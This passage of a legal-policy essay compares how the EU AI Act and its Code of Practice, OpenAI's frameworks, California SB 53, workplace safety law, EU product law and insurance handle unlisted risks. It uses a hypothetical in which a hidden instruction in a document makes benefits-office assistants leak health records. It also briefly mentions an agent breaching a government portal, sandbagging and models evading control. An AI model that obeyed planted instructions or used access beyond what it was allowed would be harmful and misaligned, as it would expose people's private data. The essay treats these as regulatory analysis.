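- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

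This is a positive definition, but it names no particular harm, and "society as a whole" could include almost anything. The main limit is therefore that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models.

### The Code's open search and its fixed list

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the definition into a procedure. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies may sign the Code to help show that they meet their duties, although signing is not conclusive proof. In Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require an open search for systemic risks and a check on four risks that always count as systemic. The open search has three steps:

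1. The company lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to take account of outside information, such as research papers and incident databases, and of incidents and near misses involving its own model or similar ones.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, which repeat the three parts of the Act's definition. Six further characteristics, such as speed and difficulty of reversal, inform the analysis but are not essential. Possible sources include what the model can do, its tendencies (such as making things up) and the tools it can use.
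3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

The four risks on the fixed list need no such analysis. They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

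Privacy, non-discrimination and non-consensual intimate images are among the example risks for signatories to draw on in step 1, but they are not on the fixed list. Other examples include major accidents, public mental health, the environment and animal welfare. Discriminatory bias also appears among the possible sources of risk. A signatory must therefore consider a privacy risk, but the risk counts as systemic only if the signatory finds that it has all three essential characteristics.

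If a company finds that a risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before putting the model on the market. Normally it must also bring in outside evaluators. The drafters thought at least 20 working days appropriate for most kinds of testing. If the company decides that a privacy risk is not systemic, it doesn't have to do any of this work for that risk. It therefore has a reason to find few systemic risks, much as a bank department had a reason to record a fraud as a bad loan.

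The Code provides some protection against this. Signatories must report their risk assessments to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also agree to read the chapter in light of its purpose and to apply the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. A company that ignored a well-known danger would probably have to defend that decision.

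### A privacy leak of 510,000 records

Suppose fifty other benefits offices use assistants built on the same model, and the same hidden instruction works on all of them. If the attackers take 10,000 health records from each of the 51 offices, they get 510,000 in total. The company that trained the model is preparing a successor and has to decide whether such a leak is a systemic risk.

The leak probably matches nothing on the fixed list. It has nothing to do with weapons, and the offices can still shut the assistants down. The manipulation category concerns people, and the attackers deceived software. The closest match is cyber offence, but that category is about models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Here the attackers hid a sentence in a document, and the model was the weak point. If they had stolen the same files by using the model to find flaws in the offices' servers,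 the company would have had a named risk to deal with, although the harm to the people whose records were taken would have been the same.

The open search gives a less certain result.

| Test | Does the leak pass? |
|---|---|
| Could it go on the list in step 1? | Yes, since privacy is one of the examples |
| Is it specific to the most advanced capabilities? | Doubtful, since weaker models also follow hidden instructions |
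| Does it have a significant impact on the EU market? | Probably, through harm to fundamental rights |
| Can it spread at scale along the value chain? | Yes, from one model to 51 offices |
| Is it hard to reverse? | Yes, but this characteristic is not essential |

The result depends on the word "specific", which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) read in three ways in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. On the strictest reading, the whole category of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude privacy leaks, but also cyber attacks, because older models can help with those too. On the loosest reading, the most advanced models need only have the capability behind the risk, even if other models share it, so privacy leaks would count. The middle reading is based on the level of risk, and a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly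 more likely or more severe. They would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the middle reading prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as special to the most advanced models.

Under the middle reading, the Code's test measures the increase in risk over older models, so, oddly, a large risk that has not grown can fail it. Suppose last year's models carry a 2% chance each year of losing 510,000 records, an expected loss of 10,200 records a year. If the new model has the same weakness and offices use it in the same way, the risk isn't specific to it, and the company may leave it out. If the new model is so capable that offices trust it with five times as many files, the expected loss rises to 51,000 records a year, and the company can't easily dismiss the risk.

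Data protection law would still apply to the offices in either case, but the company that trained the model would have no duty to test for this weakness as a systemic risk before releasing it.

### Additions to the list, and systems that comply but are still dangerous

Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed and belong to one of the existing areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement or essential services. The Commission could therefore add a new way of grading pupils but not companion chatbots as such, even if they were linked to many deaths, because emotional companionship is not one of the areas.

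When weighing the risk, the Commission must consider reports of past harm, how far people depend on the system, whether they are vulnerable and whether the harm is easy to reverse. It must also consider how well existing EU law already prevents the harm or provides redress. Good protection under another law counts against adding a use but does not rule it out, as it would in a category defined by exclusion.

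Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous, even if nobody foresaw the danger. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a national market surveillance authority that finds such a system must order the company responsible to remove the risk, whether to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The company must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. The authority reports the case to the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified.

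This power, set out in Article 82, covers only high-risk systems. One recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu seems broader, because it allows authorities to take measures against any AI system that presents a risk. But another recital on the same site limits the procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that break the transparency rules. Recitals only help to interpret a law, and Article 82 itself is clear. A homework app outside those groups that gave children dangerous advice would fall under other laws, including the general rules on product safety.

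The 2026 regulation kept the wording of Articles 7 and 82 but changed the timing and some of the enforcers. Article 82 has applied since August 2026, but the high-risk classes do not apply until December 2027, so authorities probably have nothing to use it on yet. The regulation also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a model developer sold its own assistant to the benefits office, the AI Office would probably supervise it, whereas a national authority would supervise an assistant that a separate software company had built on the model.

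The same regulation contains a true residual category. An outside organisation must assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale, and it has to apply for approval to do this using a list of codes for types of AI. The last code is for AI based on "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", with AI agents as the only example. Assessors can use it to seek approval to assess technologies that have no code yet. Like other residual categories, this one will shrink if the Commission later gives agents their own code, but that does little damage because the code only helps to match assessors with systems.

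### How intimate images got a ban of their own

In 2025 the Code's open search included non-consensual intimate images as an example. Software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude was already common, and much of it did not use the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues give it as an example of severe harm from "non-frontier image models". A company therefore probably would not have found the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities.

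Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, from their photographs. The images then spread on X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of the risks that arise when a company builds a model into a large platform.

Several EU laws already dealt with intimate deepfakes. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Data protection law covers photographs of identifiable people, and a 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing intimate deepfakes a crime. A residual category limited to harms outside those laws would not have included these deepfakes.

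The ban came about partly because lawmakers could add it to a bill already in progress, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, treats the ban as one of the main changes negotiators made to the bill. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the bill, led the effort to include the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Lawmakers took about eleven months from the Grok images to a ban in force, and would probably have needed longer if they had had to start a new bill.

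The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for this purpose, or if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such content is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it without significant technical modification.

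The European ban covers an image generator, whatever its purpose, if users can easily make it produce the pictures the ban targets and the company has done too little to prevent this. Under California's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, a lawyer has to ask whether a general assistant is the kind of product the law describes. The European ban names the harm precisely but does not require any particular safeguard. The European Parliament and Council listed possible ones, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

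The precise definition also leaves out some harms. A realistic picture that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent is usually outside the ban because it doesn't expose intimate parts, although such pictures caused much of the outcry over Grok. A teenager who makes nude images of a classmate at home is outside it too, because the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company that supplied the tool may still be liable, and the teenager may be breaking other laws.

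Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge whether the ban works, but it needs someone to find the operators and act against them. Companies also have little official guidance so far. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines on banned practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new prohibitions.

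### OpenAI's "unknown unknowns" and California's closed list

Some AI companies have written their own rules for unnamed risks. In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models that act on their own. It added another called "unknown unknowns". OpenAI wrote that its list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for new kinds of catastrophic risk.

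The four named categories had levels from low to critical, and OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high after safeguards. "Unknown unknowns" had no levels because nobody can set a threshold for a danger that has not been identified. The category committed OpenAI to keep looking for such dangers, but it could not block a model's release.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a positive test. (It has since revised its rules again.) Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met five conditions:

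- It was plausible.
- OpenAI could measure it.
- It was severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It was new, in that people could not cause the same harm on that scale without the most advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Biological and chemical threats, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself met the conditions. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It put risks it did not yet understand well enough, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, into a separate category for research. That category covered risks people already suspected, but the 2025 version had no category for risks nobody had thought of.

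The leak of 510,000 records would have fallen far short of the severity condition. The Code's drafters and OpenAI asked what the newest models add to a danger, so a serious but familiar harm could fail both tests.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has an even tighter definition. It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

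- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If all 51 benefits offices wrongly stopped payments and each put twelve people in hospital, the total would be 612, well above 50. The definition would still exclude the case, because a mistake about someone's eligibility isn't one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. An agent that broke into a government server, as OpenAI's did in Australia, might meet the condition on conduct but not the one on damage.

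A closed definition makes it easier for a developer to know what it must assess and for a prosecutor to show any failure to do so. It suits a law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as long as other laws deal with the harms it excludes.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Critics have attacked the Act's treatment of general-purpose models from opposite directions. In November 2023, during negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the dangers of AI lie in its applications rather than in the technology itself. They wanted companies that train general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. By this reasoning, a class for general-purpose models abandons the risk-based approach of the rest of the Act. Customers can use the same model to build a recipe app or a tool for controlling a power station, but the model's developer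 has the same duties in both cases.

The criticism has some force because of how the Act identifies these models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which is a measure of size. Hacker and colleagues warn that a rule based on computing power alone could miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that society hardly uses. They also report that other scholars see the systemic risk label as a precaution under uncertainty, without a clearly identified threat.

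The case for regulating applications alone is weaker. A regulator who looks only at a recipe app will not see that the model behind it can also help with a cyber attack. The Act keeps its rules for particular uses and adds duties on models. Hacker and colleagues also argue that computing power should not be decisive, because they read the Act as requiring a model to pose a systemic risk as well as have advanced capabilities.

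They argue that the definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They see no reason to limit it to risks specific to the most advanced models, since a widely used older model can also do great damage. A model can even drop out of the class when a better one appears, although its risks and users have not changed. They also object to requiring an impact on the EU market, because harm to dignity or democracy may have no clear market effect. They would instead consider the scale of the harm, whether it affects society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it is reversible, and whether it can spread in ways that are hard to predict.

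The three scholars tested the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and their own framework on three cases.

| Case | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | Yes, where a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Barely, if at all | Generally yes |
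| Climate and environmental damage | Yes, by interpretation | Yes | Yes |

Hallucinations fail the AI Act's test because they become rarer as models improve. One study the scholars cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. These models are old, but the argument depends on the direction of change. The scholars suggest hallucinations might still pass because better models state their errors more convincingly, so people may be more likely to act on them. Environmental damage passes more easily because the most advanced models use far more energy and water.

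Their verdict on discrimination is less secure. They admit that the evidence is mixed, since some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, while hidden bias seems to grow with size in some families of models. They rely partly on the fact that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The same reasoning would help hallucinations pass the test, and perhaps the leak from the benefits offices. A test whose result depends on whether wide use counts is hard for a company or a regulator to apply consistently.

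A defender of the Act could say that other rules also deal with large risks, so this one class doesn't have to cover them all. Providers of high-risk systems must consider hallucinations under Article 9, as the scholars accept, and the Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms. Those rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot that is neither high-risk nor part of a large platform.

The defender could also say that testing for every serious risk would be too expensive for small developers. Hacker and colleagues largely agree, and accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models, for example by computing power or company size, but they want that decision kept separate from the definition of systemic risk. Their proposal would let lawmakers exempt small developers but would stop large ones from leaving out a risk merely because older models share it.

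Lawmakers have not taken up the proposal. When they amended the Act in July 2026, they added the ban on intimate images but left Article 3(65) unchanged, including its references to high-impact capabilities and the EU market.

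## How do catch-all duties work in other areas of law and insurance?

American workplace law, EU product law and all-risks insurance each have a catch-all for dangers that nobody listed in advance. The scope of each depends largely on what is excluded, but generally nobody has to fix anything or pay until a particular kind of harm or danger exists. EU product law is a partial exception because manufacturers must analyse risks before anyone suspects a danger. Companies complain that they learn what a catch-all required of them only after an accident, and courts have responded mainly by reading the rules narrowly.

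### Hazards without a standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives American employers two duties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021). They must comply with the government's specific safety standards. They must also keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, a duty lawyers call the general duty clause.

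The clause itself excludes nothing. It works as a remainder because Congress wanted it for situations that the standards had missed. A House committee explained in 1970 that it would protect employees in circumstances so unusual that no standard yet covered them. The federal appeals court in Washington quoted that explanation in the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), which also sets out what the Secretary of Labor must prove:

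1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard caused death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The government must show that a violation more likely than not occurred. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, it must also prove that the employer knew or should have known about it.

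On 24 February 2010, a killer whale at SeaWorld's park in Orlando pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool, where she drowned. After investigating, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited SeaWorld for a fall hazard under existing standards. It had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited that hazard under the general duty clause (OSHA, 2012).

SeaWorld did not contest the first and third elements. It disputed the second by arguing that its training programme controlled the danger, so no recognised hazard remained. The judges relied heavily on the company's own files. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for him, including a minimum distance for guests. Its incident reports described whales that ignored emergency signals, and in 2006 a whale had repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater for about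 ten minutes. It would have been hard for SeaWorld to argue on the fourth element that protective measures were impossible, because it had already kept trainers away from Tilikum and stopped all performances in the water after Brancheau's death.

The court upheld the citation by two votes to one. The Secretary had proposed a fine of $70,000 for a wilful violation, but an administrative judge had cut it to $7,000 because there was no evidence that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law or was indifferent to safety.

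Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He called the clause "residual" and thought the Labor Department was stretching it to cover the normal activities of a whole industry. He argued that close contact with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's show as tackling is of football, and the department had said it would not ban tackling. The majority replied that barriers and distance could prevent the danger without ending the show. It did not defend the department's distinction between whales and football, because SeaWorld had not raised that point early enough. In July 2025 OSHA proposed a rule that would exempt inherently risky activities in sport and entertainment, much as Kavanaugh had wanted. The reach of the clause therefore depends partly on how far the agency chooses to apply it, which can change with the administration.

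### What the four elements keep out

The Secretary of Labor can lose even when the danger is real. In a 2006 case, the Secretary wanted postal workers who delivered letters in the dark to wear reflective clothing that met industry standards. The citation failed because there was no evidence that this clothing would have reduced the danger.

The clause also covers only some harms and some people. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit considered a company that barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high exposure to lead unless they had undergone sterilisation. The court held that the clause applied to physical conditions in the workplace, not to a policy like this one. The policy raised questions about discrimination and the women's health, and no specific standard covered it, but the clause did not apply. The clause also does not protect spectators at SeaWorld, because they are not employees.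 If an American office had caused the twelve hospital admissions in the invented benefits case, the clause would not protect the patients for the same reason.

The second element can discourage employers from keeping good records. SeaWorld's incident reports helped to prove that it recognised the hazard, much as a bank department's honest loss reports could once raise its capital charge. An employer that writes nothing down can still be found liable if the Secretary shows that the industry recognised the hazard, though this may be hard to show in a new industry with few shared records.

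### The EU's remainder of product risks

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied to consumer products since December 2024. Lawmakers wrote it because, according to a recital, it is "practically impossible" to pass a specific law for every product that exists or may be developed.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation explicitly defines its scope by exclusion. It applies where no specific EU provisions with the same objective govern a product's safety, and where such provisions exist, it covers only the risks they leave out. A product is therefore not exempt merely because another law covers one of its dangers. For example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) notes that the EU's low-voltage rules cover many dangers of electrical devices, but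 the general regulation would still apply to a device's ability to learn if those rules do not deal with it. Furniture has no specific EU safety law, so the general regulation covers it fully. A few product classes, such as food, medicines and antiques, are excluded entirely.

Companies may sell only safe products. A "dangerous product" is defined by exclusion as any product that is not safe, but "safe" has a positive definition. Under normal or reasonably foreseeable use, a safe product presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. A product is not dangerous just because a safer one exists.

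The manufacturer does much of the work of proving safety. It must analyse the risks, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. If the product meets the relevant published European standards, the law presumes that it is safe from the risks those standards cover. An authority can still act if it has evidence that the product is dangerous. Where there are no such standards, or national safety rules in their place, the presumption doesn't apply and the manufacturer has to show how it dealt with each risk. OSHA, by contrast, starts with the burden of proving every element.

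Recital 166 of the EU's AI Act treats the General Product Safety Regulation as a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. If an ordinary homework app is covered anywhere, it would be under this regulation, provided that software counts as a product.

### Apps, chatbots and mental health

The regulation defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", and does not mention software in that definition. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission interprets the definition to include apps and chatbots, and says the regulation will cover the safety risks of low-risk AI products. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

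Lawyers have questioned whether the regulation covers stand-alone software. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024) called the Commission's position controversial because the law does not expressly include such software. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought the inclusion of pure software questionable in view of the legislative process. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Project DISCO's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"* argued that including it would go far beyond the Commission's original proposal. The article also asked whether a software developer would have to put a batch number on its code, and said that an app was very unlikely to injure anyone. The batch number question is fair, since much of the regulation assumes a physical object, but the claim about injuries looks much weaker after the lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots.

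Software companies may also avoid the regulation because it does not cover services, although it does cover products that a business supplies in the course of a service. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers for a monthly fee closely resembles a service, so a court could accept that software can be a product and still exclude the chatbot.

Harm does not have to be physical. One recital repeats the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Under another, manufacturers should consider connected products' risks to mental health, especially children's. The Commission adds that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. On the Commission's reading, the maker of a companion app would have to analyse these risks before release and report accidents in which the app caused death or seriously harmed someone's health.

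A leak of private messages or an unfair refusal would count only if it also endangered someone's health or safety. The benefits office's assistant probably falls outside the regulation for a different reason, because the office uses it to process claims and does not supply it to claimants.

### All risks and named perils

A named-perils property policy lists the causes of loss it covers, such as fire, theft and storm. An all-risks policy covers accidental loss or damage from any cause it does not exclude. If a neighbour's water tank bursts and ruins a shop's stock, a policy that names only fire and theft does not cover the loss, but an all-risks policy does unless it excludes water damage.

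The two forms also divide the burden of proof differently. Under the usual rule in English and American courts, a policyholder with named-perils cover must prove that a listed cause produced the loss. A policyholder with all-risks cover need only prove an accidental loss, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion must prove that it applies. In *British and Foreign Marine Insurance v Gaunt* (1921), a dispute about wool damaged by water in transit, the House of Lords held that the owner did not have to show exactly what accident had happened.

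Despite its name, an all-risks policy covers only a defined kind of harm, which is loss of or damage to the insured property. A shop that loses customers after an embarrassing news story has no claim under an ordinary property policy, however unexpected the story was.

Cyber attacks showed insurers that their policies could cover dangers they had never considered when setting prices. Suppose a hacker changes the temperature setting on a factory's furnace and destroys the furnace. An all-risks policy that does not mention hacking would probably cover the loss. A policy that names fire might cover it too, if the furnace burned the building down. Insurers call this "silent" cover.

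In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers as well as banks, told insurers to prepare plans for reducing unintended exposure of this kind. That July Lloyd's (2019), the London insurance market, ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule applied to all-risks and named-perils property damage policies that began on or after 1 January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability insurance and some reinsurance during 2020 and 2021. Insurers could include or exclude cyber losses as long as the policy said which. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to assume in its risk calculations that the policy covered cyber losses.

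Lloyd's defined cyber risk very broadly, to include accidental loss of data as well as attacks. For some policies, whether a loss counts as cyber hardly matters. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021) pointed out that a policy against a single peril, such as flood, pays for all damage from that peril, whatever its cause. A flood policy would therefore pay for flood damage even if a hacker caused the flood by opening a dam.

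### Insurers begin to exclude AI

AI cover now seems to be following the same path, as the law firm Fenwick notes. A general liability policy pays when a business has to compensate other people, and one that does not mention AI may cover harm that AI causes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional AI exclusions introduced in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers.

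| Form | Cover it changes | Harms it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury covers wrongs such as defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, gives the forms' definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". (Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office.) A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but a model that only marks a payment as normal or suspicious is harder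 to classify, because a mark could count as a response.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion for AI in policies that protect directors, professional firms and managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for the use or development of AI, and for failing to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system.

Nobody seems to know yet how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard ones, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them and expected rapid adoption. She also thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium, because customers may avoid a policy that excludes something they use every day. Insurance Journal also cites a count by the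 broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. That increase explains insurers' nervousness, but it does not show how much they have had to pay.

Lam defended exclusions by arguing that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all. This is a reasonable argument for an insurer, which has to set a price. But while the EU's product regulation excludes risks that another law handles, an insurer can exclude a risk that no other policy covers, and the business then has to bear the loss or buy separate cover. If the company that built the benefits office's assistant had a policy with CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for the twelve patients' injuries, whereas with CG 40 48 it could not refuse on that ground.

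### A duty that comes before any harm

In all three fields the remainder is open as to causes and closed as to harms.

| | General duty clause | EU product regulation | All-risks property policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the scope | Workplace hazards that no standard covers | Consumer product risks that no specific EU law covers | Causes that the policy does not exclude |
| What triggers a remedy | A recognised hazard of death or serious physical harm that the employer could feasibly reduce | A danger to health or safety | Accidental loss of or damage to property |
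| Who has to prove it | The government | The manufacturer must document safety; authorities need evidence if the product meets the standards | The policyholder proves the loss, the insurer proves an exclusion |

The EU's product regulation also contains a counterexample, since Article 9(2) requires manufacturers to carry out a risk analysis and write technical documentation before they sell a product, whether or not anyone suspects that it is dangerous. A maker of wooden spoons has this duty just because its spoons are consumer products and no specific law covers all their risks. Pillar 2 of Basel II and the open search in the EU's Code of Practice also apply before anyone has found a risk.

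These duties require looking for danger, so it would make little sense to demand proof of harm first. They also take fairly little work, because the documentation can be short if the product is simple. The harder duties, such as a recall, still apply only after a finding of danger.

The 1988 Basel Accord fits the pattern less well, because it imposed a capital charge on "all other assets", a category for whatever was left over, without testing whether a particular asset was risky. The charge was workable because each asset already had a value in the bank's accounts, and the bank only had to multiply that value by a fixed percentage.

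### The objection about fair notice

SeaWorld argued that the general duty clause was unconstitutionally vague as the government had applied it, because nobody had told the company in advance to put barriers between trainers and whales. This lack of notice is the main objection to any catch-all duty. An employer under a general duty may not learn which precaution was required until it receives a citation, whereas a specific standard sets out the precaution in advance.

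American courts have kept the clause by narrowing it. They treat a hazard as recognised only if it is preventable, or apply the clause only if a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the proposed precaution was necessary. In SeaWorld's case, the judges found that the company could have expected the requirement because it had used similar precautions after earlier incidents. SeaWorld pointed out that California's inspectors had not cited its San Diego park after a whale broke a trainer's foot. The court answered that the case involved a different park and agency, and that those inspectors had warned that only ending work in the water would guarantee safety.

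The answer is convincing for a company with nineteen years of warnings. It also means that the clause can cover a danger that no standard addresses, but is hard to apply to one with no history. An employer whose machine fails in a way nobody in the industry has seen before has a good defence. OpenAI described its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal as a new kind of incident, and under a clause like this one, that description could help a company in court as well as in public.

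The EU gives notice through published standards, which manufacturers can follow to gain a presumption of safety. This works well for established products such as cots. New kinds of product often have no such standard yet, so authorities consider factors including international standards, the state of the art, codes of good practice and what consumers can reasonably expect. Manufacturers therefore have much less certainty where the catch-all matters most.

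Lloyd's dealt with the problem by requiring explicit wording, so both sides knew before a loss whether the policy would cover it. But Lloyd's could require this only after supervisors and insurers had identified cyber losses as a risk. An insurer cannot write an exclusion for a danger nobody has thought of, and if such a danger damages insured property, an all-risks policy still covers the loss.

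## Does the Basel case carry over to AI, and which kind of definition does better?

Basel's method of sorting losses carries over to AI better than its method of paying for them. When a bank suffers a fraud or a computer failure, it loses its own money, and its supervisor can see the whole loss. AI harms mostly fall on outsiders, have no common unit of measurement and come under several authorities. A named list backed by a residual duty would handle the best-known AI cases better than a pure exclusion clause or a cause-based definition like Basel's. But the cause-based definition would produce better records, and lawmakers could use it for reporting.

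### Unclear boundaries

A definition by exclusion is only as clear as the classes it excludes, and in banking those were not very clear. The Basel Committee admitted in January 2001 that sorting losses was often highly ambiguous, so banks might omit some losses or count others twice. Power gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Testing a market risk model against extreme price movements is part of managing market risk, but failing to run the test, as the fund allegedly did, is a kind of operational risk, even though the losses arise in the market.

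The Committee could manage the boundary because it wrote the rules on both sides. When forged papers made a bad loan worse, it could decide which rules determined the capital a bank had to hold. No AI regulator has that power over privacy, security, discrimination and product law, which legislatures and courts change separately. For example, one trial judge in Florida changed the legal position of companion chatbots when she treated parts of an app as a product.

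A category defined by exclusion has the unclear boundaries of every class it excludes, whereas a positive definition has only its own. Courts settle unclear boundaries in time, but until then the doubts add up. Suppose a category excludes whatever any of four laws covers, and for each law a lawyer is sure that it covers 20% of AI incidents, sure that it does not cover 70%, and unsure about the other 10%. If the laws are independent of each other, about 41 incidents in 100 are not clearly covered by any of them (0.8^4), so they might belong in the category. About 24 of these are clearly outside all four laws (0.7^4). The other 17, about two in five of the 41, are in doubt, although the lawyer was unsure about only one in ten incidents under each law. Real laws overlap, which would change the figures.

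### No common unit

Banks can add up frauds, lawsuits and flood damage because each cost the bank a sum of money. AI harms include a leaked diagnosis, a refused loan and a death. Courts and insurers put prices on such harms, so money can measure them too, but only when someone makes a claim. The twelve people in hospital in the invented benefits office case might never make one.

A regulator could instead score the danger before any harm occurs. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts six mechanisms of Basel III, the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to the models that AI companies use internally. Its counterpart to risk-weighted assets multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act (autonomy) and one for how many systems and people it can reach. A model trained with 100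 units of computing power, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 40. If its maker rated the autonomy at 0.4, the score would halve although the model had not changed.

Mehta expects companies to choose favourable factors, as banks chose favourable assumptions for their own models, and he proposes standard tables for assigning the factors. He admits that nobody can audit an AI company's capabilities like a balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can notice that something is missing, but no such equation exists for what a model can do. He accepts that a critic could say the scheme gives false assurance, and answers that he is borrowing the function of Basel's tools and would test the scores in pilot exercises first.

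For now, the lack of a common unit is a good reason not to attach a Basel-style charge to AI harms, but we can still have a category for them. Hospitals, for example, count deaths and broken legs under separate codes without converting one into the other.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

The Basel system used banks' self-interest. According to Power, it assumed that banks' appetite for risk could roughly match what regulators wanted, so regulators could leave much of the detail to the banks. This is plausible for fraud, because the bank itself loses money. But an AI company whose model wrongly stops a stranger's benefits loses nothing unless somebody makes it pay.

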